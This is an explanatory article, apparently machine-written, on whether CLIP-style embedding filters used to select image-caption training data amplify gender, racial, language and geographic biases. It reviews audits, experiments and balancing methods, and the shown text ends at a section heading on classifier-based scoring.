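# Whether selecting training data by model representations amplifies the biases those representations encode

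## How models choose training data, and what it means to amplify a bias

Data selection is the step at which developers choose which of the examples they have collected a machine-learning model will train on. People once did this by hand, or with simple rules about file size, language or forbidden words. Web collections are now too large for people to look through. CommonPool, the raw collection behind an academic benchmark named DataComp, holds 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. Developers therefore use an already trained model to select the examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) traces how three large datasets (LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B) were selected this way and then used to train new image models, including generators with tens of millions of users.

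If a model that selects training data treats groups of people differently, the data it selects may be more lopsided than the original collection, and the next model learns from that data. Testing whether this happens requires defining "bias" and "amplify", because each word can mean several things.

### From an example to a score

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of typically a few hundred numbers. A person can learn very little from any single number, because the information is in the positions of embeddings relative to one another. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space. OpenAI trained it on batches of captioned images, with each update moving an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

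Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the two lengths. The result runs from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1 because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. The lists (1, 0) and (3, 4) score 0.6. Real CLIP scores cluster much lower than these examples. With one version of CLIP, a score of 0.243 was enough to put a pair in the top 30% of CommonPool.

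Selection by such a model nearly always takes the same four steps: embed every example in the pool (the full set of candidates), compute a score from each embedding, keep or drop each example based on its score, and train the new model on the remaining examples. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Some compare a picture with its caption. Others run a small classifier on the embedding, or measure how close an example is to its neighbours or to a chosen set of target examples.

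The encoder and the new model may be different networks, and selection may continue during training. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) selected data this way for one of the smallest models in Google DeepMind's family of the same name. At every step, a larger teacher model and the learner both scored about 64,000 examples, and the learner trained on the half it was likely to learn the most from, according to those scores.

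### Counts, associations and quality

Sometimes "bias" refers to how much of a dataset each group makes up. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this representation bias and define it as the largest gap, across all groups, between a group's share of the data and its share of a chosen target distribution. If the target is half men and half women, a dataset that is 80% men has a representation bias of 0.3. The definition does not specify which target to use.

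The same paper defines association bias as the largest gap, over all labels and groups, between how often a label occurs among members of a group and how often it occurs among everyone else. For example, if 12% of the pictures of men and 5% of the pictures of women carry the label "pilot", the gap for that label is 7 percentage points.

Both kinds appear in LAION-400M. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran detectors and classifiers over the whole dataset and labelled almost 200 million depicted people. By head count, about 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women. In images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share of the data would predict, people labelled Black 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often.

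These groups are imputed, meaning that a tool guessed the labels rather than people stating their own. The guesses about race are uncertain. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.654 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) and with the classifier at 0.638, so the classifier agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other, and they sometimes disagreed.

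A model can also work worse for one group. A classifier may recognise a stove in a rich household but miss one in a poor household, regardless of how many images of each the dataset contains. Such gaps can persist while other kinds of bias shrink, so a report that a model is "less biased" needs to specify the kind of bias. The SigLIP 2 developers filtered their training data to even out gender. For a mid-sized model, their measure of how much it associates random objects with one gender fell from 35.5% in the previous generation to 7.3%. But on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs sorted by income, the accuracy gap between income levels only fell from 32.0 points to 31.1.

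Representation bias and association bias also respond differently to balancing the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models and switched some of them between ordinary and balanced data partway through. Representation bias depended on which data the model saw last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed slowly, depending on the total time spent on balanced data.

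### Pass rates and the arithmetic of selection

A group's pass rate is the share of its examples in the pool that survive selection. Write p for a group's share of the pool and r for its pass rate. Its share of the selected data is then

share after selection = (p × r) / (sum of p × r over all groups)

If a pool of 1,000 examples has 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one, a filter that keeps 30% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one will keep 240 and 40 examples. The smaller group's share falls from 20% of the pool to 14.3% (40/280) of the selected data.

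In this example, the smaller group's share of the selected data depends only on the ratio of the pass rates. Pass rates of 3% and 2% would keep only a tenth as much data and still leave the smaller group at 14.3%. In practice, a stricter filter also tends to change the ratio, so the same small difference in average scores lowers the smaller group's share further. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the smaller group's average three tenths of a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that passes 30% of the larger group passes about 20% of the smaller, as in the example above. If the cutoff is raised until only 5% of the larger group passes, the smaller group's pass rate drops to about 2.6% and its share of the selected data falls to roughly 11.5%.

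Equal pass rates don't rule out bias either. From a pool of 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, with half of each group captioned as doctors and half as nurses, a filter might keep 40% of the male doctors and female nurses but only 20% of the male nurses and female doctors. Men and women would both pass at 30%. But two thirds of the remaining men would be captioned as doctors, compared with one third of the remaining women, a gap of 33 percentage points that the original pool didn't have. An audit that counts only men and women would miss this, so it needs to calculate pass rates for each combination of group and label.

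### Two places where a skew can grow

Selection-stage amplification means that a group skew is larger in the selected data than in the pool. The arithmetic above covers only this stage, and measuring the amplification requires no training.

Training-stage amplification means that a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied it in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They created two artificial groups by turning some of the images in standard datasets into photographic negatives, and they controlled the bias by varying how much more often they did this in one class than in the other. The models showed no amplification when there was no bias, but they consistently exaggerated the link between group and class at intermediate levels of bias. Amplification appeared mainly where the group was easier to recognise than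 the class. When the class was easier to recognise, the models even dampened the bias early in training.

SteerViT, an image model that points to the part of a picture named in a text prompt, is a less artificial case. In its training captions, words such as "person" or "someone" refer to a man 63.0% of the time. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was shown grids of two men and two women and prompted with "the person", it picked a man 84.6% of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the grids held equal numbers of men and women and the training photographs may not have.

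Girrbach and colleagues compared how often thousands of social categories occur with women in LAION-400M and how strongly models link those categories to women. A linear fit to the co-occurrence rates predicted 60–70% of the variation in these links in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, so the composition of the data matters a great deal. The fit doesn't show whether the models copy, exaggerate or mute the skew in the data, because the categories would stay in much the same order in all three cases. LAION-400M had also already been filtered with CLIP, so its counts describe the data after selection and don't show what the filter added.

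That last problem is one of comparison. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, argue that bias only means something relative to a chosen reference, and for selected data there are three candidates:

- The pool. Comparing the selected data with it gives selection-stage amplification.
- A random subset of equal size, which somebody draws by chance from the same pool. A model trained on it differs from one trained on the selected data only in how the examples were chosen. Without it, the effect of selection mixes with the effect of having less data, and Hall and colleagues found that amplification does change with the size of the training set.
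- The encoder. Comparing the new model with it shows whether the new model is more or less biased than the one that chose its data.

Whether selection amplifies bias can depend on what the new model is compared with. The model might be less biased than the encoder that selected its data but more biased than it would have been if trained on random data. In that case, selecting data with the encoder has done harm, even though each generation looks less biased than the last.

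### What encoders are known to encode

Early evidence came from CLIP. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues (summarised by Hong and colleagues) found that CLIP put pictures of Black people into non-human categories more often than pictures of other groups, and assigned labels like "executive" and "doctor" more often to men than to women. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP linked white faces more closely with being "American".

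Later work widened the net. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Each test takes two sets of targets, X and Y (say, women and men), and two sets of attributes, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant things). For a single target w, the lean towards the pleasant is

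s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

and the effect size d is the average lean in X minus the average lean in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the lean over both sets. In 78.86% of the 3,406 results d had the same sign as the association found in people. The figure needs a pinch of salt. It includes tests of flowers against insects and of musical instruments against weapons, which are no one's idea of a social bias and which gave the largest effects. Some of the race and age tests ran, on average, the other way.

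The same study found that a model's training dataset predicts its bias, while architecture and size have no significant effect. Models trained on data filtered by a neural network showed the most bias. This result would be expected if selection amplified bias, but it might also have other causes. The datasets differ in many ways besides their filters, and the bias estimate combines tests of social bias with tests about flowers and insects, on which better models score higher anyway.

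*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still found gender bias in one version of CLIP. Across 42 professions, the bias measured 0.381 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). Switching off the four network components most responsible for the bias lowered it only to 0.362.

An association in the embedding space matters for selection if it affects the scores. This seems to happen in retrieval, where a model ranks items by cosine similarity, much as a filter does. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how much closer each face in a balanced set was to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, then measured the average pleasantness of the 500 words the model retrieved as closest to that face. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, using three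 encoders, the correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in retrieval averaged 0.83. A high correlation is not very surprising, since both quantities come from the same embeddings. Earlier studies that fine-tuned the model between the two measurements often found a weak link, so an encoder's bias may not pass unchanged into a model trained on the data it selects.

The most direct evidence of how a filter would behave comes from captions that are equally true of every face. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared neutral captions such as "a photo of a person" with computer-generated faces that varied in race and gender, with age, pose, lighting and expression controlled. CLIP's cosine similarity was significantly higher for Asian women than for all other groups, and significantly lower for Black men. A filter with a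 fixed threshold would therefore put Black men at a disadvantage, though the effect on their pass rate depends on the size of the gap relative to the ordinary spread of scores.

Encoders also work unevenly across languages. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested how often an encoder ranks the right caption first for an image:

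| Encoder | Six languages with much training data (English, Chinese and others) | Five with little (Swahili, Bengali and others) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 78.1% | 44.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 63.3% | 21.7% |

These figures suggest that the score is a much weaker indicator of whether a caption fits its picture in Swahili than in English, so a filter would be closer to guessing on Swahili captions. The figures are not pass rates, however. The problem is also hard to fix at the output. When Han and colleagues erased the part of the embedding that reveals the language, retrieval in the weaker languages barely changed. When they replaced an internal state of the network, three layers before its final projection, with the state for the English translation, MetaCLIP 2's result for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, so the problem builds up inside the network.

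Finally, encoders can place images of some groups closer together than images of others. *Towards Fair Face Verification* reported in 2023 that a face-recognition model's embeddings were more similar among African faces than among Caucasian faces, and more similar among women than among men. The encoder may not be the cause, since the pictures themselves can lack variety. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses similarity within a group to measure how homogeneous a generator's pictures of that group are. Such closeness could matter a lot to a filter that discards examples for lying too close together, though it makes no difference to one that compares pictures with captions.

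### Neither sufficient nor necessary

An encoder's bias affects the selected data only if it changes the scores a selection method uses and those changes affect which examples the method keeps. Assessing a method therefore means checking whether it keeps examples at different rates across groups, or across combinations of group and label, and whether a model trained on the selected data is more skewed than one trained on a random subset of the same size.

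Selecting data with a biased encoder does not always amplify the bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a filter that drops image-text pairs with low similarity, together with their own balancing algorithm, which evens out perceived gender and removes its correlation with occupation. If the balancing comes after the filter, it can remove any gender skew the similarity scores introduced. Balancing need not reduce quality, since in their test the share of images whose correct caption ranked in the top five rose from 86% to 87%. But it works only for labelled attributes, and they concluded that balanced data alone was not enough for fair behaviour in use.

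Data selection can also introduce bias without a biased encoder. The curators of C4, a large collection of web text, removed pages using a list of forbidden words, with no embeddings involved. Hong and colleagues recount that Dodge and colleagues found the list was more likely to remove text that mentions marginalised identities.

A model built on top of an encoder can show a bias that tests of the encoder do not find. SteerViT adds trained layers to a fixed image encoder and a fixed text encoder. On one set of matched faces, Azizi and colleagues found that crime words made it point at the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often than occupation words did. In the text encoder, crime words were no closer to "Black" than occupation words were, and without a prompt the image encoder did not favour the groups that the full model singled out. The association arose in the added layers, mostly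 the last two. SteerViT points at people within a picture and does not select training data, so this is an analogy. But many selection methods also train a small scorer on top of a fixed encoder, and an audit of the encoder alone could miss a bias in the scorer.

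## Filtering image and text pairs by their similarity

The CLIP filter keeps a captioned image only if CLIP places the image and its caption close enough together. Developers used it to build the LAION datasets. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), these remain the most common substitute for CLIP's own training data, which OpenAI never released. The filter is also useful for studying selection-stage amplification, because the pool behind DataComp is public and anyone can count what it contains before and after filtering.

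### From a web page to a training set

The candidate pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software collects every image on those pages that has alt text, a description that browsers show when an image fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. Hong and colleagues report that 22.1% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites had no alt text, and that 10.9% of those with alt text had only filler such as "blank". Some site owners write alt text to attract search engines rather than to describe the picture.

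Developers first remove duplicates, broken links and, with separate tools, pornography. They then embed each remaining picture and its caption with CLIP, compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and keep the pair if the similarity is above a threshold.

The similarity threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's developers instead kept the best-scoring 30% of their pool, which put the threshold at 0.281 with a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. A threshold therefore means little unless the encoder is named. Filtering left LAION-5B with 5.85 billion of roughly 50 billion pairs, fewer than one in eight. Some developers then filter again by other scores, such as a prediction of how attractive an image looks.

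In each case the developers picked the threshold that gave the best models on a set of tests, mainly of object recognition. They did not base the choice on who was in the pictures. OpenAI had written in CLIP's documentation that any deployed use of the model was out of scope.

The *LAION-400M* dataset (2021) includes each pair's similarity score. Users can therefore tighten the threshold but not loosen it, because the dataset leaves out the dropped pairs. Auditing pass rates requires those pairs, so the main audit uses CommonPool instead of LAION.

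### How an accurate caption can score low

Developers use the filter to remove captions that don't match their pictures. But the similarity score also depends on what CLIP learned, and an accurate caption can get a low score for at least two reasons.

One cause of low scores is a lack of similar pairs in CLIP's training data. OpenAI gathered CLIP's 400 million pairs by searching for about 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. If those pairs rarely showed a certain kind of dress or ceremony, or rarely used a certain language, training did little to move the representations of such images towards those of their captions. These pairs will score low whether or not the caption is right.

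The other is stereotype, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. Take two photographs of sheriffs, alike except that one shows a man and the other a woman, both captioned "a sheriff". Suppose one direction in the embedding space corresponds to gender. Along it, the man's photograph sits at +g, the woman's at −g, and the caption at c. Call the contribution of everything else to the score s. For embeddings of length 1, the scores are

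man: s + g × c

woman: s − g × c

If the word "sheriff" leans towards neither men nor women, c is 0 and both photographs score s. If it leans towards men, the man's photograph scores 2gc higher than the woman's. With s = 0.245 and gc = 0.005, his scores 0.250 and hers 0.240, so a threshold of 0.243 keeps his and drops hers, although the caption is equally true of both. Girrbach and colleagues list this gap, called "similarity bias", among earlier measures of bias in CLIP. It is the difference between an occupation word's expected similarity to pictures of men and to pictures of women in that occupation.

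*DebFilter* (2026), which presents a method for removing bias from image generators, scored generated pictures of people in various occupations against a neutral prompt, a male one and a female one. Pictures of men tended to score higher with the neutral prompt, while pictures altered to show women scored higher with a prompt like "A female sheriff". Leaving gender out of a caption therefore seems to lower the score of a woman's picture but not a man's. However, the test compares prompts for the same picture, so it doesn't establish that pictures of women score lower overall.

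Stereotypes can also raise a score. Hong and colleagues recount that Birhane and colleagues constructed examples in which a misogynist or racist description would pass the filter and a reasonable one would fail.

### What the filter removed from CommonPool

Hong and colleagues ran the filter on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. With the larger CLIP model and the 0.243 threshold, the filter kept 3.84 million. CommonPool has no information about the people in it, so they imputed groups from the captions, faces and websites.

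Hong and colleagues searched the captions for identity terms, using the list from Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4's forbidden words. They set aside "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes. Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions containing other identity terms. The C4 audit had found a similar pattern, and the similarity is surprising because CLIP was not trained to detect offensive text. The other identity terms are a better comparison than the whole pool. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, and this must be at least partly because they are in English.

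They also looked for skewed associations by comparing each common word's pass rate in captions that mention women with its pass rate in captions that mention men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often alongside words for women, and "technology", "career" and "person" more often alongside words for men. This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the published lists contain only the words with the widest gaps, and a search through many words will always turn up some wide gaps by chance. Chance may explain why the men's list also includes "Texas" and "comfortable".

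They ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000 of them, of which about 11,000 had exactly one face. Among these single faces, 42.1% more were labelled male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The male pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher, which, combined with those two figures, implies that about 28.6% of the men and 24.8% of the women passed. In other words, women's share of the faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%.

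A second way of labelling gave a similar answer. Hong and colleagues took the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 people who stated their own gender and race, and embedded the photographs with CLIP. They then gave each face from CommonPool the label most common among its nearest neighbours in the database. For gender, they kept only the faces whose neighbours all agreed:

| | In the pool | Passed | Pass rate |
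|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 3,070 | 847 | 27.6% |
| Labelled female | 2,444 | 608 | 24.9% |

The male surplus rises from 25.6% to 39.3% on these counts. Chance alone would produce a gap in pass rates this wide about one time in 43.

The filter's largest effect is on language. A language detector labelled 35.5% of a random sample of 100,000 captions as English, and 48% of those passed the filter. Since the filter keeps 30% overall, about 20% of captions in other languages must have passed, and English must have grown from roughly a third of the pool to about 57% of the selected data. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. Web addresses with non-Western country endings and websites hosted in non-Western countries also tended to have low pass rates.

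Hong and colleagues use "exclusion amplification" for the overall pattern in which groups already underrepresented in the pool pass the filter at lower rates than overrepresented groups. The pattern is clear across languages, where pass rates rise with a language's frequency in the pool (p < 0.001). The term is narrower than selection-stage amplification. A filter that made a balanced pool lopsided would amplify a skew, but this wouldn't be exclusion amplification because no group was underrepresented in the original pool.

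Hong and colleagues suggest that filtering with CLIP favours whatever is already common because CLIP gives high scores to the kinds of data it trained on, so the filtered dataset comes to resemble CLIP's own training set. This is plausible and would explain the English result, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the original data.

### Results that do not fit the pattern

Faces labelled Black passed the filter most often, followed by those labelled Latino, White and Asian, so filtering increased the number of Black and Latino faces relative to White ones. Exclusion amplification did not hold here, since it would have given the highest pass rate to faces labelled White, which made up 66.8% of the single faces labelled by race. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women.

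This is also nearly the reverse of the pattern in the controlled experiment by Hausladen and colleagues. With neutral captions and computer-generated faces, CLIP gave its highest scores to Asian women and its lowest to Black men. The captions may explain the difference. Every face in the experiment had the same captions, whereas captions on the web vary from face to face, including in their language and the kind of website they were written for. If many pictures of people labelled Asian have captions in Asian languages, the penalty for language could outweigh any advantage for the face. Hong and colleagues didn't split the face results by language, so this is a guess. Either way, tests of an encoder on neutral captions seem to be a poor guide to its pass rates on real data.

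The race labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. The method labeled race correctly in 90.6% of held-out photographs from the Chicago Face Database, but in only 65.0% of those of Latina women. Because it uses CLIP's own embeddings, its labels reflect how CLIP groups faces, which is not quite the same as how people would describe themselves.

The gender result depends on age. Among younger faces, those labelled female were more common than those labelled male and more likely to pass. Above the age of 20, those labelled male were more common and more likely to pass, and this was still true for people in their sixties. In each age range, the filter excluded the less common gender at a higher rate, which fits exclusion amplification but not a simple preference for men.

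Captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious occupations were slightly less likely to pass the filter, whereas an earlier audit of text filters had found the opposite.

Hong and colleagues then repeated the geographic analysis on English captions alone. The gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. Bias against certain languages therefore accounts for much of the geographic gap, but apparently not all of it.

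### Why pass rates differ

Pass rates can differ between groups without any bias in the encoder, because websites differ a lot in how they write captions. Among the categories of website that Hong and colleagues examined, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Their customers find pictures by searching with words, so these sites have a strong incentive to describe them well. Images of a group that appears often in stock photos would therefore pass more often even if the encoder treated all groups alike.

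Hong and colleagues accept this, and say they haven't shown that changing only the demographic group would change the chance of passing the filter. They argue that the disparities matter anyway. This is right for the next model, which trains on the selected data whatever the reason for the selection. But the remedy depends on the cause. A better encoder might help if the encoder causes the disparities, but it might do nothing if the captions cause them, and the developer would then have to rewrite the captions or set separate thresholds.

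Hong and colleagues also didn't train any models on the selected pairs, so their audit can't show whether a skew of this size affects a model.

### What English-only data does to a model

Because the filter strongly favours English, experiments on English-only training data are relevant. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models (close relatives of CLIP) on three versions of Google's WebLI web dataset. The first had only pairs with English captions, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pairs as the second with every caption translated into English. They trained three models on each version, using 10 billion examples for each model.

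| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks worldwide (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The models trained on English-only data did better on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and worse on all the other tests. One of them mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households in Dollar Street was 32.5 points with English-only data and 27.4 points with translated global data. Switching from English-only to translated global data lowered accuracy for North America and Europe and raised it for Africa and South America.

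Removing the language filter is only part of the remedy. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were within the margin of error. The test prompts were in English, so a model whose training was spread over many languages was at some disadvantage.

Pouget and colleagues also introduced a test that uses no text. They fitted a simple classifier to the image encoder's embeddings to predict the country where a photograph was taken. With up to 25 example photographs per country from GeoDE, accuracy was 23.2% for the English-only models and about 37% for both kinds of global model. The English-only encoders had evidently learned much less about what different places look like.

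The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about the CLIP filter. The English data is a smaller subset of the global data, and it wasn't compared with a random subset of equal size. The experiment also tested a language filter rather than a similarity filter. Pouget and colleagues did use an encoder trained on global data to score all the pairs and remove about 60% of them, and global data still beat English data on the diverse tests afterwards. But both datasets had been filtered, so this comparison doesn't measure the filter's effect.

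They found that the trade-off is milder than it appears in the table. When half of the training mix was English data and half was translated global data, the model recognised 48.3% of the landmarks and scored 69.7% on ImageNet. This mix achieved about four fifths of the gain on landmarks while losing less than one point of ImageNet accuracy. The order of training also mattered. Starting with global data and finishing briefly on English raised landmark accuracy above the English-only level without lowering ImageNet accuracy, while starting with English and finishing on global data never quite caught up.

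### Filtered data against a random sample

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared CLIP-filtered data with a random sample of the same size and language, a comparison the other studies lack. From a pool of 100 billion pairs, they used CLIP to select 5 billion with English captions. They then drew a random sample of 5 billion English pairs and trained the same kind of model on each dataset, so neither language nor the amount of data can explain a difference. They also built a third dataset of 5 billion pairs with their own filter, which they had trained on multilingual web data to tell matching captions from mismatched ones.

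These are the results after each model had seen 30 billion examples. All figures except those in the last row are error rates, so lower is better throughout:

| | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Their own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-oriented tests, average | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity tests, average | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Recognising objects, Dollar Street | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
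| Guessing the country, GeoDE | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Gender representation bias | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

The CLIP filter raised scores by about one point on the Western tests and lowered them by more than five on the diverse ones. This is the best evidence that similarity filtering, besides favoring English, harms a model's knowledge of the world outside the West.

The size of the harm depends on the task. The diversity average combines six tests, and the three that involve identifying where a photograph was taken account for about five sixths of the increase in error. Error rose much less on object recognition, by two points for the household objects in Dollar Street and one point for the everyday objects in GeoDE. A filter that drops images with locally specific content could well produce this pattern, but so could one that selects clean product photographs whose backgrounds don't reveal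 the location.

The filter also made the model worse for rich households and for Europe. In Dollar Street, the error rate rose from 67.0% to 67.9% for households with the lowest incomes and from 34.3% to 37.8% for the richest. The gap between them narrowed from 32.7 points to 30.1 because errors rose more for the rich, so reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement. On GeoDE, errors rose in every region. The increase was largest in West Asia (1.4 points) and Southeast Asia (1.3) and smallest in Africa (0.6).

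Surprisingly, representation bias, here the model's tendency to match pictures of random objects with "male" over "female", was less than half as large with the CLIP filter as with the random sample. The bias fluctuated during training, but the filtered model had the lower bias at all five points where Wang and colleagues measured it. Hong and colleagues had found that the same kind of filter increases the surplus of men in a dataset. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the pools are different, but a filter that raises the share of men's faces in a dataset evidently need not produce a model that is more biased towards men. The score for random objects may depend less on how many men are in the data than on what else their captions mention.

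Changing the encoder didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues' own filter lowered the diversity average even more, although it improved recognition of household objects at every income level they list.

### Balancing the data after the filter

If a filter skews the data, a developer can try to correct the result. The balancing algorithm of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gives every example a weight q between 0 and 1, which becomes its chance of staying in the dataset. Let s be 1 if an example shows a member of some group and 0 if it doesn't, let π be the target share of the group, and let y be 1 if a certain label applies. The algorithm looks for weights that satisfy two conditions as nearly as possible:

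average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition brings the group to its target share of the data. The second brings it to the same share among the examples with the label, which removes the link between group and label. Suppose a filter has left 200 male doctors, 100 male nurses, 100 female doctors and 200 female nurses, and the target is half women. The first condition already holds. The second holds if male doctors and female nurses get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1, which leaves about 100 of each. This removes a third of the data, but in the experiments the loss was only about a tenth.

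Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried balancing on pairs that had already passed a similarity filter. To measure the remaining bias, they showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. With 0 meaning no preference, the largest preference across occupations fell from 38.8 to 29.9 on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes. Balancing therefore removed 12% to 28% of the measured bias. One likely reason the rest remained is that models also learn stereotypes indirectly. A model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men in other pictures.

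They tried to block such routes by also separating gender from things like computers and briefcases. That reduced representation bias further but made association bias harder to reduce, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

On data with little filtering, balancing improved image classification but made models worse at matching pictures with captions. This was because balancing discards pictures of people, who hardly appear in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of the pictures in a standard captioning test. Balancing no longer made matching worse once Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added the similarity filter and switched to a newer type of model. Because they changed both at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. They also didn't compare filtered and unfiltered data when neither was balanced, so the experiment shows what balancing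 can repair but not how much of the damage the filter had done.

### What newer datasets do instead

One alternative is to leave the filter out. WebLI-100B, the pool of 100 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues sampled, has harmful images and personal information removed but is not filtered by quality or language. With the total amount of training held fixed, increasing the number of unique examples from 10 billion to 100 billion made no significant difference on Western tests, but it raised a mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken from 35.9% to 41.7%.

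More data did little for other kinds of bias. Models trained on WebLI-100B still matched a random picture with "male" over "female" about 85% of the time, and their associations between gender and occupation were no weaker. Wang and colleagues also report that the larger dataset reduced gaps in accuracy between groups. Their figures support this for regions, but for income only in the smallest model:

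| Accuracy gap (points) | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| By income, small model | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| By income, mid-sized model | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| By income, large model | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| By region, small model | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| By region, mid-sized model | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| By region, large model | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The large model's income gap fell by nearly a point, but it had been 32.2 with only 1 billion examples, so the drop looks like noise.

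An unfiltered pool is also unbalanced. Seven languages, including Bengali, Hindi and Swahili, together made up only 0.8% of WebLI-100B. When Wang and colleagues raised each of them to 1%, the error rate for guessing which country a GeoDE photograph came from fell from 57.9% to 53.3%, while the error rate on ImageNet rose by only 0.3 points.

Developers who keep the filter can translate captions into English before scoring them, as *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes. This changes the mix of original languages in the data that passes the filter. Models trained on that data still did better when OpenAI's CLIP scored the pairs. Translation directly addresses the largest disparity that Hong and colleagues found, though a caption about an unfamiliar ceremony may still score low in English.

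Other methods select pairs by the words in their captions instead of by similarity. MetaCLIP's developers compiled a list of queries from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, found the pairs whose captions contain each query, and sampled from each query's matches so that common topics don't crowd out rare ones. Embeddings can't penalise a group of people at this step because no encoder scores the pairs. However, the list of queries limits which topics are covered, and a pair is excluded if its caption contains none of them.

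It is unclear whether this leads to less biased models. Ghate and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models and estimated how much bias each family of datasets adds compared with CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. The estimates were close for MetaCLIP (0.314), LAION (0.333), OpenAI's own data (0.351) and DataComp (0.360). Only the data selected by networks trained specially for filtering had a much higher estimate, 0.608. If scoring pairs with CLIP strongly amplified this kind of bias, LAION and DataComp should be further from MetaCLIP than they are. The comparison is rough, though, because the datasets differ in more than their filters.

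A practical drawback of selecting by caption is that captions often don't describe what is in the picture, so balancing the captions doesn't balance the images (*DINOv2 Meets Text*, 2024). The paper therefore applies MetaCLIP's method to the captions, then clusters the images and balances the clusters too. But clustering requires a measure of image similarity, which comes from an encoder.

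## Scoring examples with a classifier built on embeddings

Developers train classifiers to judge qualities that comparing an image with its caption doesn't measure, such as whether the picture is attractive or violent. The classifier is often a very small model that takes an encoder's embeddings as input. Developers have used such classifiers to find attractive pictures, to remove violent or sexual ones, and to find "high-quality" web pages for language models.

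The classifier can also introduce bias, because it learns from examples that people or other models have rated. If it passes one group's examples more often than another's, the cause may be the ratings, the encoder, or real differences between the groups' examples in the pool. Most audits measure this gap without establishing its cause.

### How a scoring layer works

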